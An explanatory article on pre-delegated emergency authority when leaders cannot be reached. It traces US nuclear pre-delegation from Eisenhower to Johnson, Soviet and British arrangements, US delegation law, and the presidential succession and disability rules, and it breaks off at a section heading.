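# Pre-delegated authority for emergencies when leaders cannot be reached

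## What pre-delegated authority is and what problem it solves

Pre-delegated authority is permission that a head of government gives a named official or commander, before an emergency, to make a decision that normally belongs to the head of government alone. The permission takes effect only when stated conditions arise, usually including that nobody can reach the leader in time.

Pre-delegated authority addresses a timing problem. Constitutions and statutes tend to reserve the gravest decisions for one person, but some emergencies do their damage before anyone can find that person, explain what is happening and get an answer. Better telephones help, but an attack may destroy them, and the leader may be in surgery or on an aircraft with a bad connection.

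Most of the writing on the subject concerns nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers apply the nuclear experience to cyber conflict in their chapter *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. They describe pre-delegation as a policy of letting lower-level commanders use special weapons "under carefully prescribed conditions". The chapter's title comes from instructions that President Eisenhower approved in the late 1950s for commanders who had no time to ask him, but the practice is much older. Feaver and Geers point out that naval commanders sailed for centuries with written orders setting out what their governments expected of them once they were beyond communication range.

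### Neighbouring arrangements

Pre-delegation is a form of delegation, in which an official gives another person power to decide in the official's name but stays in office and can take the power back. Ordinary delegation handles routine business. For example, a 1951 executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 3—The President*, lets the Secretary of the Interior appoint members of the National Park Trust Fund Board without asking the president. It also lets the secretary pass that power to a deputy, which lawyers call subdelegation. The secretary can use the power on any working day, but the holder of a pre-delegated power (the official or commander who receives it) cannot use it until the conditions for it arise.

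Standing authority is power that an official holds at all times, whether or not the leader can be reached. Feaver and Geers give the example of system administrators, who may not need special permission to block malicious traffic because they already have the authority to protect their own networks. A drafter can easily turn a pre-delegation into standing authority by leaving out the condition that the leader cannot be reached.

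Succession transfers every power of an office. When a US president dies, for example, the vice president becomes president and acquires even the many powers that have nothing to do with the emergency. Feaver and Geers think this is too slow and too blunt for a nuclear crisis, because an attack could kill or cut off much of the line of succession at once, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. A pre-delegation can be as narrow as the leader likes, and it ends when the leader can be reached again.

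The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), which the US emergency-management agency FEMA wrote for federal departments, defines devolution as the transfer of authority and responsibility from an organisation's primary staff to other staff. For example, a regional office might take over the work of a flooded headquarters. Feaver and Geers use the word for something closer to succession, in which military command passes from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the next senior officer. They doubt its legality and worry about "multiple presidents" if communication with top leaders is restored and then fails again.

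Under pre-delegation, a person still judges whether the conditions hold and whether acting is wise, whereas an automatic rule removes that decision. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, as Feaver and Geers describe it, provided for a nuclear response if sensors detected the physical signs of a nuclear strike.

### Four ways for a leader to be absent

Officials who speak of an unreachable leader may have any of four situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

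If the leader is dead or incapacitated, the law usually gives the power to a successor, and pre-delegation only covers the time until someone establishes the facts and finds that successor. Temporary disability is less straightforward. A Justice Department memorandum (1981), written days after a gunman shot President Reagan, considered succession and delegation separately because a briefly disabled president might need one and not the other.

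The central case for pre-delegation is a leader who is alive but out of contact. No vacancy exists, so no successor has any claim to act, but nobody entitled to decide is available. Without prior permission, a subordinate must either exceed the law or let the damage happen. A US nuclear plan of 1968, which Feaver and Geers quote, applied if the president "has been killed or cannot be found". Both conditions can trigger the same authority, but they need different rules for ending it, because a president who is found resumes command and one who has been killed must be replaced.

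A leader may be reachable but undecided. Feaver and Geers describe a Cold War worry that a commander would come under attack while political authorities delayed. But the delay may be deliberate. They observe that civilians might accept a tactical loss to keep a conflict from escalating. A holder of pre-delegated authority who acts while the leader is still thinking has overruled the leader. Eisenhower's instructions depended on whether time permitted "a specific decision by the President", and a hurried commander might stretch that wording to cover a leader who is undecided. A drafter who wants to exclude this case should do so explicitly.

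Last, nobody may have told the leader, perhaps because a watch officer misread the signs or a department hoped to fix the problem itself. The remedy is a duty to report, with a recorded attempt to reach the leader required before officials can use the delegated power. Pre-delegation does not solve this problem and could make it worse, since officials who can act alone have less reason to contact the leader.

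### The decision clock

Whether pre-delegation would help in a particular emergency is mostly a matter of addition. The time from the start of the emergency to an effective response is

*total = detect + assess + reach the leader + decide + transmit + carry out*

Somebody must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, contact the leader and obtain a decision. The order must then reach the people who will carry it out, and they need time to do so. The later steps are necessary even when one person has sole authority. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that a US president who orders a nuclear strike must first prove his identity to military officials with codes from a card he carries, and then transmit the launch order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces.

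Suppose malicious code enters a government network and will disable the country's hospital systems in 60 minutes, and only the prime minister may order technicians to disconnect the hospitals.

| Step | Minutes needed | Clock if only the prime minister may decide | Clock if an official on duty holds the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Assess | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Reach the prime minister | 30 | 55 | (no such step) |
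| Decide | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Transmit | 5 | 70 | 40 |
| Carry out | 10 | 80 | 50 |

Needing the prime minister's approval adds a half-hour search, so the technicians finish 20 minutes too late instead of 10 minutes before the deadline.

The same example also shows the limits of pre-delegation. If detection takes 30 minutes instead of 15, the official on duty finishes at 65 minutes and the hospitals still go down. If the line to the technicians is dead, the order does not reach them, whoever gives it. On 11 September 2001, air-defence commanders received an order to shoot down hijacked airliners but did not pass it to their pilots. The permission also does not help if finding its holder takes more than 10 minutes, because that uses up the whole margin. The example also assumes that the official decides as quickly as the prime minister would. A specialist might be quicker, but a junior officer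 facing the hardest decision of their career might well be slower.

So pre-delegation changes the outcome only for deadlines between 50 and 80 minutes. The prime minister can decide if there is more time, and if there is less, nobody can act soon enough and only an automatic response could work. Feaver and Geers expect some cyber attacks to be too fast for anyone to respond, since the damage is often complete before a commander has collected any evidence, and they consider some automation inevitable for network defence.

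Better communications could also close the gap. If they cut the search for the prime minister from 30 minutes to 10, the total falls to exactly 60. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) ranked systems that give leaders more time to decide among the wisest things a government could pay for, and named missile defences and more robust links between the president and his advisers. In their earlier chapter, he and Geers had noted that hardening communications against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, whereas pre-delegation is "essentially free". That is true of the budget, but pre-delegation adds risk because more people can then make the wrong decision.

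### The parts of a grant

The size of that risk depends heavily on how the permission is worded. A usable permission specifies who holds it, what triggers it, which acts it allows, the limits on those acts, a duty to report and when it expires.

For the invented hospital case, the delegation might read as follows. The holder is the duty director of the national network centre. The authority takes effect when two separate monitoring teams have confirmed that the code is spreading towards the hospitals and calls to the prime minister on two different lines have failed for five minutes. The director may then disconnect the hospital network, but may not touch the emergency telephone system or pass the power to anyone else. The director must report to the prime minister's office at once and in writing within a day. The authority ends when the prime minister or a lawful successor comes on the line,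 and any disconnection lapses after twelve hours unless one of them confirms it, which is called ratification.

The trigger can require five minutes of calls only because there are ten minutes to spare. If it required fifteen, the grant would always come into force too late. Every safeguard in the trigger takes time, so the drafter should calculate whether there is enough before adding one.

Official practice covers most of this list. FEMA's directive requires a written delegation to state the authority, its limits, exceptions and duration, whether the official may re-delegate it, the circumstances in which it begins and ends, and how people will be notified. Agencies must tell officials in writing beforehand that they might receive authority, and must review the documents periodically. The directive also encourages agencies to name positions instead of people, so that a resignation does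 not leave the authority unassigned, though they may name people where a power requires particular training. Its requirements for delegations include notice that one has taken effect but not a later account of how the official used it, which is a serious gap for an emergency power.

The hardest part is deciding when the authority ends. In principle it should end as soon as reliable contact returns, but Feaver and Geers doubt that anyone could manage the handover cleanly in a fast-moving crisis. Orders may already be on their way down the chain of command. It is also hard to decide how much latitude to give, because whoever writes the grant is planning for events that nobody can picture well. Narrow conditions may not fit the real emergency, while broad ones leave the holder to make policy.

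### What US law allows a president to delegate

Section 301 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code is the general American rule for delegating presidential functions. It allows a president to authorize the head of an executive department or agency, or any of its officials whose appointment requires Senate consent, to perform functions that the law gives to the president. The official can then act without the president's approval or ratification. The delegation must be in writing and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The president may attach conditions, may revoke the delegation at any time, in whole or in part, and remains responsible for what the official does.

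Under section 302, the U.S. Code's *Scope of delegation of functions* (2024), the general permission in section 301 does not apply where a statute forbids delegation or names the officer who may receive the power. Section 302 also preserves any inherent right the president has to delegate, so section 301 may not be the only basis for delegation.

Under section 301, a president cannot delegate power directly to an ordinary duty officer, whose post does not require Senate confirmation. Someone higher up would have to pass the power down, or the grant would need another legal basis. The statute also does not require ratification afterwards, so a president who wants that check must write it into the delegation as a condition.

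Feaver and Geers report that no president ever published the nuclear delegations in the Federal Register, despite the publication rule. Secrecy makes it harder for an enemy to plan around the arrangements, but it also leaves legislators and voters unable to judge who holds which powers. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, raises the related complaint that presidents have sometimes delegated such powers in ways that departed from limits set by Congress.

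### Always and never

Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the always/never dilemma. A nuclear force must always work when a legitimate leader orders it to, even after a surprise attack, or it will not deter. It must also never work by accident or without authority. In his Senate testimony, Feaver said that measures which serve one demand tend to damage the other, and gave pre-delegation as an example. Spreading authority to lower levels may defeat an enemy's plan to strike first, but it raises the risk of unauthorised use, or of use by "someone confused in the fog of battle". His chapter with Geers adds a third demand, civilian control, which pre-delegation supports in law but strains in practice.

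Pre-delegated authority is meant for use when the leader cannot be reached, so the person who holds it cannot depend on the leader for a code or a countersignature. The holder must already have everything needed to issue a valid order. As Feaver and Geers point out, the holder can therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command. No wording of the delegation can remove this risk, so the arrangement depends on the holder's integrity.

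Refusing to pre-delegate is also dangerous, a problem Feaver calls the paradox of control. When superiors keep such tight control that subordinates could not do their jobs in a crisis, the subordinates have a reason to invent work-arounds, and the superiors may never learn of them. With a written grant of authority, the leader at least knows who might act. Feaver sees no permanent solution and argues that governments must revisit the balance as threats and technology change.

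Specialists place nuclear command systems on a spectrum from assertive to delegative control. Under assertive control, the central authority keeps the ability to use the weapons to itself, for example through permissive action links, which are locks that disable a weapon until someone enters the right code. Under delegative control, commanders in the field have what they need to act. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (the abbreviation stands for nuclear command, control and communications) also distinguishes positive control, which ensures that weapons can always be used when authorised, from negative control, which ensures that they are never used without authorisation. States have shifted back and forth between assertive and delegative postures, according to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet.

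Permission to use weapons is also separate from the ability to use them. A commander may hold a signed grant but lack the code, which makes the grant useless in the emergency it was meant for. Another may have working weapons but no grant, so that only discipline prevents their use.

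## Advance permission to use nuclear weapons

On 18 April 1956 President Eisenhower gave American air-defence forces permission to fire nuclear weapons at attacking aircraft without asking him first. In May 1957 he signed a much wider authorization, which also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on US forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. He meant both to stay secret. Most of what historians know about them comes from papers the government released from 1998 onwards, with many passages blacked out.

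The wider authorization did not take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* is a September 1958 review of a draft by Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, written when the work had already taken more than a year. Eisenhower approved a text early in 1959, and officials kept revising it until May 1960. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, turned the text into separate orders for each commander.

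### The terms

Only a few senior officials and commanders held this authority. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists among them the heads of Strategic Air Command (which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles), European Command and Atlantic Command. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation, according to the National Security Archive (2001), the Washington research institute that obtained many of the documents. The 1957 authorization allowed the power to be delegated no lower than the commander of a numbered army, fleet or air force. Eisenhower later became stricter. The National Security Archive reports that in December 1958 he did not want even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive the power without his specific approval.

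A commander could act when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or someone lawfully acting for him. An early draft from February 1957, summarised by Wellerstein (2020) in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, distinguished between a commander who could not obtain a decision and one who judged that there was no time for one. Others can check afterwards whether a telephone line was dead, but it is much harder to check whether a general was right to think he had no time to use it. The final wording combines the two cases, and "clearly" is the only word in it that raises the standard of proof.

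The permission also required an attack, which the draft Lay reviewed defined as "a major hostile assault" posing an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to major US forces. Lay noticed that the draft's examples stretched this definition. A single submarine trying to slip into a major American port counted as an attack. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified aircraft or submarine taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether, during a war in the Middle East, it might belong to someone else.

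The permission also covered conventional attacks. Burr points out that if Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the head of European Command could have used nuclear weapons first.

What a commander could do depended on the kind of attack. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the rules in 1964, and the National Security Archive's account of his memorandum and the related papers gives this scheme:

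| Situation | Duty to consult the president | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approach the United States, or submarines prepare to fire missiles at it | None | The bombers and submarines |
| Soviet forces attack major US forces overseas | "Every effort" consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not automatically Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | The same | Soviet territory |

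Eisenhower thought that destroying a bomber high in the air or a submarine at sea was "a very much less serious matter" than striking a country, because few civilians would be near the explosion. But the drafters had trouble separating defence from retaliation. The 1958 draft let commanders fire at all parts of an attacking force, including those still inside Soviet-bloc territory. Lay remarked that with long-range weapons this might amount to retaliation. Some of the final instructions were still secret when the rest were released in 2001, so outsiders could not be sure that the drafters had separated the two.

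The Joint Chiefs assumed that if retaliation was needed, the president would know about as much as the Pentagon did and would give the order himself unless communications had become impossible. Their orders to the bomber force, printed in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, required proof that a nuclear attack had occurred, obtained through procedures the president had approved. The commander also had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation", and the authority ended as soon as anyone could reach the president or his lawful stand-in.

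The parallel orders to the Atlantic commander required him to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. The loss of communications was therefore both the reason the president could not decide and the evidence that the attack had happened. That reasoning is sound only if nothing short of a nuclear attack could cut every channel at once. As a precaution against error, the orders also required the commander to warn his bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets, but ballistic missiles cannot be recalled.

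The February 1957 draft states the limits on weapons most plainly. A commander could use only the size and number of weapons that the situation required, and only against the military targets that it required him to strike. He had to report any use to the president immediately. The Joint Chiefs' orders have a matching section on "operational limitations", but censors removed most of it.

### Why Eisenhower agreed, and what he feared

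The air-defence permission arose because anti-aircraft missiles of the 1950s were too inaccurate to hit fast, high-flying bombers reliably, whereas a nuclear warhead could destroy a bomber even with a near miss. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT, advised Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of air defence and to give the military "advance authority for the instant use" of them. The panel thought the few minutes after radar detected the bombers would be too short to get permission and fire. It also calculated that all the air-defence warheads together would have roughly the explosive power of a single strategic bomb. These details come from the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which draws on research by the historian Christopher Bright. Bright found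 that air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal by 1961.

The wider authorization was meant for a different danger, a surprise attack on Washington that killed the president or cut him off. Without it, Soviet weapons could destroy the retaliatory forces while they waited for an order. Burr thinks Eisenhower could tolerate the dangers of pre-delegation because he believed Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction. A president who thought war likely might have seen a larger risk in giving generals this power.

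Eisenhower was still uneasy about the wording. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", although he conceded that a rapid response might need more delegation. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that the text must not give commanders licence to use the weapons. He asked Gates to meet the commanders in person so that they all understood the instructions the same way. He was concerned that an honest officer might misread imprecise wording, and does not seem to have doubted the commanders' discipline.

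The State Department objected that keeping control in the president's hands was a great political advantage, though Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did not press the point. Dulles also expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil or even expel American forces. To prevent leaks, Eisenhower would let only six or seven top commanders read the instructions, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody. The authority to defend forces abroad was also subject to any agreement with the host country.

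The air-defence permission was already public by then. General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, told *U.S. News & World Report* in September 1957 that his forces could use any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". Almost nobody noticed until a *New York Times* reporter picked up the interview a year later, and the Pentagon then discovered that it had cleared the interview for publication.

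### How the authority spread in the Pacific

Eisenhower's plan depended on only a small number of people holding the authority. The best-known evidence that this number grew comes from Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In 1959 and 1960 he worked on a study of nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, who led US forces in the Pacific. Felt let the team "talk to anyone, see anything", Ellsberg recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, and the team visited every command post in the region.

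According to Ellsberg, Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of nearly every day, and during those hours Felt held the president's authority. Ships and bases in the western Pacific lost contact with Hawaii just as regularly, so Felt had passed the authority to the next level of command on similar terms. The 1957 authorization would have allowed him to give it to the commander of a numbered fleet, but doing so would have gone against what Eisenhower said in December 1958.

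Some lower-ranking officers seem to have concluded for themselves that they could order a nuclear attack. In The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), a New Zealand newspaper report of a news conference, Ellsberg describes a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, with targets in Russia and China. The major "felt he could order these planes into action". His belief doesn't show that anyone had given him that authority, but a local commander who wrongly believes he has permission can do as much harm as one who has it, if nothing physical stops him.

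Most of this account comes from one witness, Ellsberg, and the surviving papers support it only partly. He was publicly describing Eisenhower's delegation two decades before the documents confirmed it, and the Pacific commander was among those who received instructions in 1968. The papers do not confirm that authority was delegated further to officers under Felt.

If Ellsberg was right, commanders in the Pacific routinely lost contact with the president, so making their authority conditional on lost contact was a weaker safeguard than it appeared in Washington. With reliable communications, that condition would rarely have been met. In the Pacific, the decision depended entirely on the commander's judgment that an attack was under way, and he had to make that judgment without the people best placed to correct him.

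The number of holders also matters for simple arithmetic reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of using the authority by mistake, independently of the others. Over ten years the chance of at least one mistake is

*1 − 0.9999^(10 × number of holders)*

With seven holders this comes to about 0.7%, and with seventy to about 6.8%. Nobody knows the true rate, and holders would not really be independent, because one crisis would strain all of them at once. Even so, a president who tries to limit the risk by choosing a few trusted officers loses most of that protection if each officer quietly appoints ten more.

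### Kennedy and Johnson

On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy took office, Eisenhower's aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the contents of the emergency satchel later known as the "football". *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes one item as a book of the existing advance authorizations. By the end of the month, Bundy had warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

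Kennedy left the instructions in place. They therefore applied through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

The missile crisis showed how hard it can be to narrow such a permission quickly. The rules for Florida allowed air-defence forces to use only conventional explosives. General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defence, protested that he already had authority to use nuclear weapons and that most of his Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft units had only nuclear warheads. A Pentagon officer checked and found that Gerhart was largely right, as there were just two conventional warheads at each of 34 sites. The battalion on its way to Florida did have conventional warheads, and the Joint Chiefs kept the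 restriction, with an exception if events elsewhere pointed to a general attack. In most other places, an order to hold back nuclear weapons would have left Nike-Hercules batteries almost unarmed.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, came to think that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". In January 1963 he told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Fourteen months later he nevertheless recommended that Johnson approve an updated set of instructions. Johnson, who understood them to be basically the same as Eisenhower's, approved them on 26 March 1964.

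That autumn, pre-delegation became an election issue. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, spoke about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him on 22 September to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

By then the instructions had the code name Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) shows that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible. The plan alarmed Johnson's advisers when they reviewed it in October 1968. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy,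 told Johnson, "This was dangerous," and the Joint Chiefs agreed.

The new version, which Johnson approved on 15 October, let commanders make a limited response against the country that had attacked and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Burr reads the change as a sign that Washington now accepted a nuclear stalemate, because Soviet forces could survive an American strike and hit back. The revised instructions also specified who would exercise the personal authority of the Pacific, European, air-defence and bomber commanders if they too were unavailable.

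So for more than four years, Johnson's standing orders would have turned an accident into a war with two countries. A president who was alive and in contact could have asked who had fired and why. The orders would have taken effect only if he was dead or could not be reached, and they left less room for judgment than he would have had.

Less is documented after 1968. Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance file to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, but the available papers do not show whether President Nixon changed anything. Ellsberg said in 1977 that he had heard Nixon renewed the authority with modifications, and that he did not know what President Carter had done. According to the National Security Archive, Carter's staff found that the White House procedures they had inherited for a surprise attack were "neglected, rusty, and out of date". Bruce Blair, a former missile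 launch officer who became an analyst at the Brookings Institution, concluded that pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s.

### Locks and second persons

Until the early 1960s, obedience was the main barrier to a commander launching an unauthorised nuclear strike. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* records that a presidential directive of June 1962 called for permissive action links, which are coded locks on weapons, in NATO, and that the project received the highest national priority in March 1963. The first links were fairly simple devices that interrupted a weapon's arming circuit until someone entered a number. Engineers later built the links deep inside the warhead and designed them to disable it after too many wrong guesses.

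A commander with pre-delegated authority also needs the codes to unlock the weapons. Once he has them, the lock no longer restrains him, though it still stops a thief, a mutinous pilot or the major at Kunsan. A government that wants both the lock and the pre-delegation therefore has to store codes at the level of command it trusts to act alone.

Commanders had reason to dislike locks, which could delay or prevent a launch. Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until the 1970s so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. American missile submarines had no comparable lock during the Cold War, because their crews might not hear from anyone after an attack. In the late 1990s the Navy added a safe whose combination arrives with the launch order.

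The nuclear two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. It requires two qualified people, each able to recognise a wrong act by the other. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both, and officers in a second launch centre normally have to agree before the missiles are launched. Some weapons could not meet the rule, such as the hydrogen bombs carried by F-100 fighters in the Pacific. The F-100 had one seat, so the pilot was alone with the bomb after take-off.

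Neither measure restrains someone with delegated authority whose orders look authentic. Two launch officers comparing codes cannot tell whether the general who sent the message first tried to call the president.

### Cuba, Perimeter and the letters of last resort

The Soviet Union faced the same difficulty in Cuba in 1962. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet force there, had close to 100 warheads for short-range weapons, as well as the warheads for the missiles that caused the crisis. At a conference in Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, said that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had given Pliyev spoken permission to use short-range nuclear rockets against an American landing if he could not reach Moscow. Staff officers drafted a written order giving this permission in September 1962, but the defence minister did not sign it. Historians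 still disagree about what Pliyev was authorised to do.

When the crisis began on 22 October, Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to defend Cuba without nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it explicitly forbade him to use them without its approval. Both governments withdrew this authority when war looked close. But as far as historians know, Pliyev's warheads had no coded locks, so the withdrawal worked only because the order reached him and he was willing to obey it.

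On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges on B-59, a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, its exhausted captain believed that war had begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, persuaded him to stop. Witnesses disagree about how close the crew came to firing it.

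Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, entered service in 1985. Former Soviet officers have described it as only partly automatic. Leaders who feared an attack could switch it on in advance. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communication links to the General Staff had failed, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets would fly over the surviving missiles and broadcast orders to fire them.

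On that description, Perimeter pre-delegated the final launch decision to junior officers, provided that sensors showed the conditions had been met. It also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait when a warning was ambiguous, since a leader could switch the system on knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. But a sensor fault could have put a few isolated officers in charge of the whole arsenal when they had every reason to think their country had been destroyed. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

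In Britain, a new prime minister writes the same letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The commander keeps it in a safe and opens it only if an attack has destroyed the British state and its chain of command. The prime minister's options reportedly include ordering the submarine to retaliate, ordering it not to, placing it under an ally's command and leaving the decision to its commander. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

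Unless the prime minister's letter says "use your own judgment", the prime minister has already made the decision, and the commander must establish that the conditions for opening the letter have been met. The American instructions left the decision itself to whoever held them. The British commander also has more time, because he can listen from a hidden submarine for days before concluding that nobody is left to give orders, whereas an American general in 1959 had bombers on runways that Soviet weapons might hit within minutes. The weakness of the British system is that a crew can launch without a code from shore, so it depends heavily on the officers aboard.

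### Deterrence against the risk of mistake

Pre-delegation can deter a first strike, because killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It may also reduce the pressure on the president to launch on an early and uncertain warning, since he knows that retaliation does not depend on his own survival.

Secrecy weakens the deterrent half of this argument, because an enemy who does not know about the commanders' authority may still believe that a strike on Washington would prevent retaliation. Eisenhower's instructions made retaliation more likely after deterrence had failed, but they could deter Soviet planners only to the extent that those planners guessed the instructions existed. He kept them secret largely because of the allies.

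The argument for advance permission also weakened as weapons changed. In the late 1950s, American retaliation depended on bombers that might not survive long enough for anyone to find a successor to the president. From 1960, the United States had missile submarines at sea that an enemy could not easily destroy, so a lawful successor could decide hours later whether to retaliate, and there was less need for a general who could act at once.

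The case against pre-delegation is that a commander may act when there has been no attack, or may start a nuclear war over a conventional defeat. McNamara and Bundy both made versions of this argument while in government. The evidence on the other side is that no commander is known to have used the authority, including those in the Pacific who, by Ellsberg's account, held it for hours nearly every day. This is some evidence of their discipline, but it is little guide to how they would have behaved if their radar screens had been full of aircraft and Washington had not answered, because that never happened.

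A narrow permission to retaliate after a confirmed nuclear attack is defensible for the general war that Eisenhower feared in 1957, when bombers were vulnerable and telephone lines fragile. Permission to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons is much harder to defend, because a commander who was losing a battle would have had to decide whether it was worth a nuclear war. Constitutions leave that sort of decision to elected leaders. Johnson's advisers evidently came to the same view in 1968.

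### What is public about US practice today

Officially, only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service described in 2024. Nothing published in 2025 or 2026 appears to name anyone with pre-delegated nuclear authority or to rule out that someone holds it.

The older evidence is thin. When the first documents came out in 1998, the Clinton White House declined to comment, but unnamed sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said that some elements of pre-delegation still existed. In 2012 Burr wrote that the public record did not show whether pre-delegation survived or plans to protect the line of succession had replaced it. Even general descriptions of nuclear command can be hard to obtain. Aftergood (2019) reported in *DoD Doctrine on Nuclear Operations Published, Taken Offline* that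 the Joint Chiefs posted an unclassified edition of their nuclear doctrine that year and soon took it down.

Official statements that the president has sole authority over nuclear weapons do not rule out pre-delegation. A commander acting under a pre-delegation uses the president's power in the president's name, so an official could truthfully describe the president as the only source of authority. Johnson's 1964 denial was blunter, and he made it six months after signing the instructions.

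## Who holds power when a leader dies, is disabled or disappears

The nuclear instructions of the 1950s and 1960s supplemented the ordinary rules of succession. Under those rules, when an American president dies, the vice president takes over at once, without a vote or a signature. Transferring power because of disability takes longer, since somebody has to establish that the president is disabled. The rules barely address a president who is healthy but cannot be found.

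### The line of succession

The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 applies only when neither a president nor a vice president can serve. The U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024) lists death, resignation, removal, inability and failure to qualify as the possible causes. The Speaker of the House is first in line to act as president, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate, who is by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator, and then the heads of the executive departments, from the secretary of state to the secretary of homeland security. PolicyRisk's *Vacancy in Offices of Both President and Vice President*, a summary updated in April 2026, still lists the two congressional leaders first.

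A Speaker must resign the speakership and the House seat before acting as president. If there were no vice president and the president needed two hours of surgery, the Speaker would have to leave Congress to fill in, and might well refuse. A cabinet secretary who takes the presidential oath also gives up the cabinet post, and can then be replaced as acting president by a Speaker or president pro tempore who becomes available later. Specialists call this bumping.

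The act doesn't say who decides that a president and a vice president are both unable to serve.

### Disability under the 25th Amendment

The 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers a president's disability so long as there is a vice president to take over. The president can hand over power voluntarily under section 3, or other people can declare the president unable to serve under section 4. All declarations go in writing to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate.

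| Step | Who must act | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| President hands over power (section 3) | President alone | Takes effect when the president sends the letter |
| President takes it back | President alone | Takes effect when the president sends the second letter |
| Others declare the president unable (section 4) | Vice president and a majority of the 15 department heads, so at least eight | Vice president takes over immediately |
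| President replies that there is no inability | President alone | President resumes unless the others object within four days |
| The others object | Vice president and at least eight department heads | Congress must meet within 48 hours if it is not in session |
| Congress decides | Two-thirds of both houses to keep the president out | 21 days, after which the president resumes |

Most lawyers think the vice president stays in charge during the four days, although the text could be clearer.

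Section 3 of the 25th Amendment works for a planned operation but not for a president who is already unconscious, because the president must sign the transfer of power. George W. Bush signed before being sedated for colonoscopies in 2002 and 2007. Joe Biden also signed before being sedated in November 2021, and Kamala Harris was acting president for about 85 minutes.

Invoking section 4 takes as long as finding nine people and persuading them to sign. The amendment doesn't require them to meet, so they could probably sign separate copies, but the search alone could take the whole hour that technicians had in the invented hospital attack. Congress may substitute another body for the department heads, but not for the vice president. Bills to create such a body have failed. If the vice president is dead, missing or also in surgery, nobody can use section 4, and the government falls back on the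 Succession Act, which has no procedure for establishing a disability.

### How departments plan for an absent chief

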